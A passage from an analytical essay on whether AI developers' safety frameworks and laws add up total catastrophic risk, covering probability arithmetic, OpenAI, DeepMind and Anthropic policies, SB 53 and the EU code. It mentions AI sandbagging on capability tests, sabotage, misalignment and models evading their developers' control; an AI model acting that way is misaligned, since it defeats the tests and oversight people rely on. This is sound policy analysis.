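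Multiplying the probabilities of many steps can understate the risk. Six steps with a 50 percent chance each give a total of 1.6 percent if they are independent. If the first has a 50 percent chance and each later step has an 80 percent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the total is 16 percent. An analyst can also lower the estimate by splitting the scenario into more steps. Twenty steps that each seem 90 percent likely give a total of only 12 percent, although some of them may be nearly certain once the others have happened. Even a careful estimate for one scenario excludes the risk from other scenarios.

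A list of routes can also overstate the total risk. The analyst may count one route twice under two names, or describe how each route begins without considering what might stop it. Even a long list doesn't show that the total risk is high, since a hundred routes with a one-in-a-million chance each add up to at most 1 in 10,000.

The routes may also share a step. Four independent routes, each with a 10 percent chance of leading to catastrophe, give a total chance of 34 percent. Suppose all four require someone to build an AI that people can't control, which has a 20 percent chance of happening, and that each route then has an independent 50 percent chance of leading to catastrophe. Each route still has a 10 percent chance, but the total falls to 19 percent. Sotala's routes all require fairly advanced AI, although he argues that dangerous abilities could appear well before superintelligence,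 which would make this shared step more likely.

According to the EA Forum page, both kinds of model are simplifications, because a disaster might need two conditions together or a third one alone. A fault tree can represent this with AND and OR branches, and it shows where routes share a step. In the example with a shared step, adding six more routes raises the total only from 19 to 20 percent, while halving the chance of the shared step halves the total. The two sides would therefore learn more from arguing about that step than about the number of routes.

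## Do AI safety frameworks and laws consider the total?

AI developers publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they do when a model has them. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each choose a few severe risks and set thresholds for each separately. Anthropic also commits to an overall assessment, but gives no method for it. The European Union's code of practice calls for a judgement on overall risk, while California's law counts only harm from a single incident.

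### Five tests for a tracked risk

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company tracks three kinds of capability that could cause such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI tracks a capability only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and immediate or irreversible.

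Nuclear analysts usually drop a hazard because its risk is small or because the plant can already withstand it. Some of OpenAI's criteria for including a risk have little to do with its size. A danger that nobody can measure may still be large, and harm that builds up slowly may end up greater than sudden harm. Requiring measurability makes sense in a policy that ties safeguards to test results, but it gives no reason to think that the excluded risks are negligible.

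OpenAI keeps a second list, called Research Categories, for capabilities that could cause severe harm but don't yet meet the criteria. These include long-range autonomy, nuclear and radiological risks, and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). The company handles persuasion outside the framework, through rules on model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. None of these risks has a threshold that could trigger safeguards under the framework.

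The test results in all three tracked categories also rely on the assumption that the model is not sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly. A model that sandbagged could get misleadingly low results in all three, so the results are not independent evidence of safety.

OpenAI's framework has two thresholds: "High" for models that could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and "Critical" for models that could open up unprecedented ones. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reports that OpenAI stopped distinguishing between "low" and "medium" risk in 2025. That simplifies decisions, but a model just below "High" in all three categories is now classified the same way as one far below it in all three.

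Before that change, OpenAI gave each model an overall rating equal to its highest rating in any category. A maximum does not reflect the number of risks. If three independent risks each have a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the maximum is 2 percent, but the chance of at least one catastrophe is 5.9 percent. Under the current framework, OpenAI decides on safeguards category by category and has no rule for adding up the remaining risk.

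Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025 version) works in a similar way. The company identifies the main foreseeable paths by which a model could cause severe harm, then sets a "critical capability level" at the minimum ability a model would need to follow them. This first step excludes paths that are minor or hard to foresee. The levels cover weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research, and the framework also takes an exploratory approach to misalignment. The framework does explicitly assume that, for every risk on the list, its safeguards will do much less for society if other developers don't adopt similar ones.

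### Anthropic's four threats

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, uses "catastrophic risk" only for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. It sets thresholds for four threats: known types of chemical and biological weapons, novel types of these weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research.

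Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a risk report on its models and activities as a whole. For each of four threats, the company estimates the risk left after its safeguards. Anthropic's policy then requires an overall risk assessment and an explanation of whether the benefits justify the risks. The policy covers the overall assessment in one short sentence and gives no method for combining the four threats.

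The first of these reports, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, explains how the company chose them. One consideration is expected damage:

expected damage = Σ pᵢ × hᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of harm i and hᵢ is its size. This is the sum that an estimate of total risk would need, but Anthropic uses it to decide which threats deserve priority. Sometimes it makes rough estimates, and sometimes it reasons informally. It also asks whether AI clearly adds to the risk, and gives lower priority to attacks that have been rare or less damaging in the past unless there is a specific reason to expect AI to change that.

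Anthropic argues that concentrating on a few threats produces better safeguards than spreading its effort over many. This is a good argument about which threats to work on, but a risk that deserves little further study can still belong in the total risk estimate, as with solar flares at the AP1000.

The most notable omission is cyberattacks, which Anthropic researches but leaves out of the core threats in its August 2026 report. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on that report, Zvi Mowshowitz finds this odd, although he understands the argument that cyber risk is "insufficiently catastrophic on its own". Applied to one risk at a time, the same argument could exclude any number of risks that are large when added together.

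### From four ratings to one judgement

The February report gave the following ratings.

| Threat | Anthropic's rating |
|---|---|
| Sabotage by AI models | Very low but not negligible |
| Automated research and development | Very low |
| Known types of chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

Anthropic's overall judgement was that the risks were low "for each of our priority threat models", though it cautioned that faster AI progress was difficult to analyse. Strictly speaking, this is a statement about four separate risks rather than their total.

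Anthropic (2026) says on its policy's web page that the reports "quantify risk across all our deployed models". But the ratings are words, which can't be added up. If, purely for illustration, "very low" meant 0.1 percent a year and "low" meant 1 percent, the four ratings (three "very low" and one "low") would add up to 1.3 percent. Four "low" threats would add up to 4 percent and ten to 10 percent, and Anthropic's sentence would be equally true in all three cases.

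Some of the threats also change the risk from others. The February report measures the harm from sabotage partly by how much it would raise the chance of a later catastrophe of the kind described under automated research. Anthropic gives priority to forms of sabotage that could raise that chance by at least half.

Suppose the chance of such a catastrophe is 2 percent, and there is a 10 percent chance of sabotage that raises it by half. Sabotage then adds:

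0.10 × 0.5 × 2% = 0.1 percentage points

If analysts later raise the 2 percent estimate to 10 percent, the contribution from sabotage rises to 0.5 points, even though they have learned nothing new about sabotage. A team that rates sabotage separately therefore needs to know what the team studying automated research has concluded.

Anthropic notes in its policy that if AI sped up AI research enough, all the other threats on its list, and more, could develop very quickly. Stating this dependence openly helps, but the caveat includes no estimate of how much the four ratings should change.

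METR (2026) reviewed the February report's section on automated research and thought its argument overlooked the possibility that research would speed up greatly before AI could fully automate it. That would matter for the total because the other threats could start growing while the rating for automated research still looked reassuring. METR also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as negative, and recommended a larger sample.

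The policy allows reviews of this kind to cover only part of a report. When it requires a full outside review, at least one reviewer must see each section, though Anthropic can divide the sections among several reviewers. Specialists will probably judge their own sections better, but the assumptions that link the sections may get little outside scrutiny unless someone also reviews the whole report.

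### A sum with one shared assumption

Anthropic's August report comes closer to the form of a probabilistic risk assessment. As Mowshowitz describes it, the report defines misalignment risk as the total expected catastrophic harm that safeguards fail to prevent. It divides the risk it covers among three kinds of misalignment: kinds already known, unknown kinds that would appear in many situations, and unknown kinds that would appear only in particular ones. In symbols:

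covered risk = Σ Pᵢ × Hᵢ × Uᵢ

Here Pᵢ is the probability of misalignment of kind i, Hᵢ is the expected harm if it occurs, and Uᵢ is the fraction of the harm that safeguards don't prevent.

Mowshowitz accepts the formula as true by definition but doubts that it is useful, because he doesn't know how anyone would add up the expected harms. Anthropic states its conclusions about the terms in words such as "low" and "very unlikely". The formula is still useful without numbers, because readers can see which term each argument is meant to show is small.

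The report also identifies what the terms have in common. Its first claim is about the limits of current models' abilities, and Anthropic acknowledges that many of the later claims would fail if this one were false. A reviewer with little time can therefore check that claim first.

The small chance that this claim is false could account for most of the risk, as with the 50 reactor pathways that depended on one assumption. If each of the three terms contributes 0.1 percent when the claim is true and 5 percent when it is false, a 4 percent chance that it is false raises the expected total from 0.3 to 0.9 percent.

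The report covers eight pathways to harm from misalignment and argues that this list is sufficient. Mowshowitz disagrees because the developer has already considered and prepared for these eight, so they are not a fair sample of the pathways it hasn't foreseen. He is right that safeguards against the listed pathways are weak evidence about the rest. Kaplan and Garrick accounted for unlisted scenarios by adding a row called "other" with its own estimate, but here that estimate would rest on very little evidence.

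Anthropic left some room for error. According to Mowshowitz, its arguments supported a "very low" risk rating for the covered pathways, but it chose "low" because it had become less certain. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company raised its broad rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Choosing a higher rating is a little like adding an allowance for the omitted pathways. But the allowance has no stated size, so a reader can't tell whether it would cover a ninth pathway or ten more.

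Anthropic's policy addresses the risk that can gradually build up from many small approvals. Each report must discuss notable changes in safeguards since the last one and how they affect overall risk. The company also promises to try hard to keep lasting changes from significantly increasing that risk. The policy resembles the NRC's rule that plant owners track the combined effect of their changes, but unlike that rule, it has no baseline figure for comparison.

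### Does anyone add up the developers?

Anthropic writes in its policy that the overall level of catastrophic risk from AI depends on several developers. Its reports therefore describe both the risk its own systems add to everyone else's and the risk there would be if every developer had similar models and practices. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an independent analysis, also notes that the reports cover both overall and marginal risk.

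The marginal figure can be misleading when developers offer similar products. Suppose five companies each sell a model that could help an attacker, and the chance of a catastrophe is 1 percent a year as long as at least one of these models is available. If one company withdrew its model, attackers would use another and the chance would still be 1 percent, so each company could truthfully report a marginal risk of zero.

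Anthropic's second quantity avoids this mistake, because an industry of five similar companies has a 1 percent risk. The company also promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if the model's marginal contribution is small.

But imagining that every developer is like Anthropic can give a different total from adding up the risks of the developers that exist. Suppose Anthropic has a 0.5 percent chance each year of an accident inside the company. Five companies with the same risk would have a combined risk of about 2.5 percent a year. If the other four were each three times as risky, the sum would be 6.5 percent.

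Anthropic has to analyse its competitors' models and safeguards only if it judges the industry-wide risk to be high and justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that its own contribution to that risk is small. Even then, it can see little of what other companies do internally. A regulator or an independent body would be better able to calculate the total risk without counting the same attackers several times.

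### Fifty deaths in one incident

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, from a single incident. The incident must also involve certain behaviour by the model:

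- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The single-incident test leaves out harm that is large only in total. If a model contributed to 100 separate incidents that each killed 40 people, 4,000 people would die, but no incident would reach the threshold. If agents stole $5,000 from each of a million people in unrelated thefts, the losses would be $5 billion, but none of the thefts would count.

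The answer also depends on how people divide events into incidents, as it did with the two colours of asbestos. The 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face would presumably count as one incident, since they worked together on one target. It is less clear how many incidents there would be if a flaw made copies of a model damage a thousand unconnected companies in the same week. The damage would have a shared cause but happen in separate events, and the law has no rule on whether to count by cause or by event.

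There is a reasonable case for the test. Without it, any product with enough users would eventually pass 50 deaths, as cars do every day around the world. Legislators wanted to single out disasters that ordinary liability and consumer law might not handle, and many victims in one event is a workable sign of such a disaster. The test is a poor measure of the total harm from AI, but measuring that is not SB 53's stated purpose.

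The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, and didn't require them to come from one incident. Its threshold was higher than California's, but many smaller harms could in principle have reached it together. Amendments agreed with the governor then brought the act close to SB 53, so the single-incident test probably applies in both states.

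Anthropic's policy uses the company's own plain-language definition of catastrophic risk instead of California's, and the company deals with legal definitions in separate documents. OpenAI (2026) also published a separate document, its Frontier Governance Framework, to explain how its practices fit the California law and the European code. A reader who wants the total risk for one company may therefore have to combine documents that define the harm differently.

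California's law does bring together some information from developers, who report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. From 2027, the office must publish anonymised summaries, which could show that several companies have had the same problem, as happened with the testing contractor Irregular. But the reports cover only incidents that have already happened, which probably won't include the rarest disasters.

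### The European code

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closer to considering total risk. Companies that sign it must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also follow a set process for identifying others. After analysing each risk, they decide whether that risk is acceptable and whether the overall risk is. They must include a safety margin to account for the limits of their evidence.

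The definition of systemic risk in the EU's AI Act refers to significant effects on matters such as public health and safety that can spread at scale. It doesn't require those effects to come from a single incident, so many small harms could qualify together.

The European list also partly makes up for omissions in some developers' own lists. OpenAI handles persuasion outside its main framework, and Anthropic leaves cyberattacks out of its core threats, but the code requires signatories to assess both.

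The code does not specify how to work out the overall risk from the separate risks. A company might add estimates, take the worst rating, or have experts discuss the results and reach a conclusion. These methods can give very different answers. The code also does not require anyone to add one company's overall risk to another's.

### Models of the total

Some researchers want to apply the nuclear method to AI more directly. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) argues that current methods rely on selective testing and undocumented assumptions, often with no serious attempt to assess all the pathways to harm. In its framework, assessors work systematically through a model's capabilities, knowledge and access to the world, and trace how each could lead to harm. They record their evidence and assumptions, assign each risk a likelihood band and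 a severity band, and then combine the assessed risks in a report card.

Probability bands are easier to defend than exact figures, and they can still be added. If ten separate risks of the same severity each have a probability between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, the expected number of harms is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. That range is tenfold, but it is enough to show that the total may lie in a higher band than any single risk. A report card that listed the ten risks without adding them would not show this.

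*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) maps the steps from the first hazard to the final harm for six risks, including cyberattacks and both sudden and gradual loss of control. It also describes each risk along seven dimensions, such as whether anyone intends the harm and how far it reaches. Its stated purpose is to find places to intervene. An analyst could also look for steps that appear in several of the maps and include them as shared causes in a model of total risk.

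In late 2025, the research organisation SaferAI published more detailed estimates for a narrower subject, in nine quantitative models of AI-assisted cyberattacks. Each estimates the number of attackers, how often they try, how likely they are to succeed and how much damage they do. Experts, and language models simulating experts, judged how these numbers would change with an AI model's scores on cybersecurity tests. A simulation then repeatedly drew values from their estimated ranges to produce a distribution of losses.

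Losses in dollars are easy to add, but the nine models cover only nine kinds of attack, and adding their loss estimates could count the same criminals more than once.

An estimate can get the average loss right and still understate the chance of extreme losses if it treats AI's effects on different attacks as independent. Suppose ten kinds of attack each cost $1 billion a year without AI, and AI is equally likely to leave the losses from each kind unchanged or multiply them by five. The expected total is $30 billion. If AI's effect on each kind of attack is independent, the chance that losses exceed $45 billion is about 1 percent. If AI multiplies the losses from either all ten or none, that chance is 50 percent. A simulation that draws the ten effects separately would miss most of the chance of an extremely bad year, because the same model's abilities help with every kind of attack.

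### Are the numbers too uncertain to add?

Many people who assess AI risk would object that such totals look more precise than they are. AI has no equivalent of the thousands of reactor-years of experience with nuclear power, and the systems change every few months. Anthropic writes in its policy that it can't yet say in much detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. METR points out that surveys like the one in the February report have trouble getting well-calibrated answers. If one estimate could be wrong by a factor of a hundred, adding it to three better ones produces a total that is almost as unreliable.

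Uncertainty is a strong objection to publishing a figure such as 1.3 percent as if someone had measured it. It is a weaker reason not to combine the risks at all, because a developer that calls its overall risk "low" has already combined them somehow. If the developer can't tell whether four low risks make a low total, that overall rating is uncertain too.

A developer could also combine risks without a best estimate of each. It could choose one definition of catastrophe, group risks that affect each other or share safeguards, and give each group an upper bound it is prepared to defend. It could then add an entry for all other risks, much like the budget for omitted nuclear risks.

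| Group | Upper bound on the chance of catastrophe per year |
|---|---|
| Sabotage and automated research | 0.3% |
| Chemical and biological weapons, known and novel | 1.0% |
| Cyberattacks | 0.5% |
| Everything not listed | 0.5% |
| **Total** | **2.3%** |

If the bounds are correct, the total is also a valid upper bound, whether or not the groups are independent. The table would still be useful if the true risk were a tenth of this total. If the company had set a limit of 3 percent beforehand, it could stop there. If the limit were 1 percent, it would have to reduce the risk or find better evidence, and it could start with the group that has the largest bound.

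The bounds would still come from judgement, and a company under commercial pressure might choose convenient ones. If the company published them with the assumptions behind each group, outsiders could at least challenge specific numbers. Someone who thinks 0.5 percent is far too low for everything not listed could substitute another figure, which is hard to do when the company describes the risk only as "low".

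If a developer could say only that its unlisted risks were below 10 percent, its upper bound on total risk would be almost 12 percent, even if every listed risk was well under control. The developer wouldn't have the evidence to call its overall risk low, though that wouldn't mean a catastrophe was likely.
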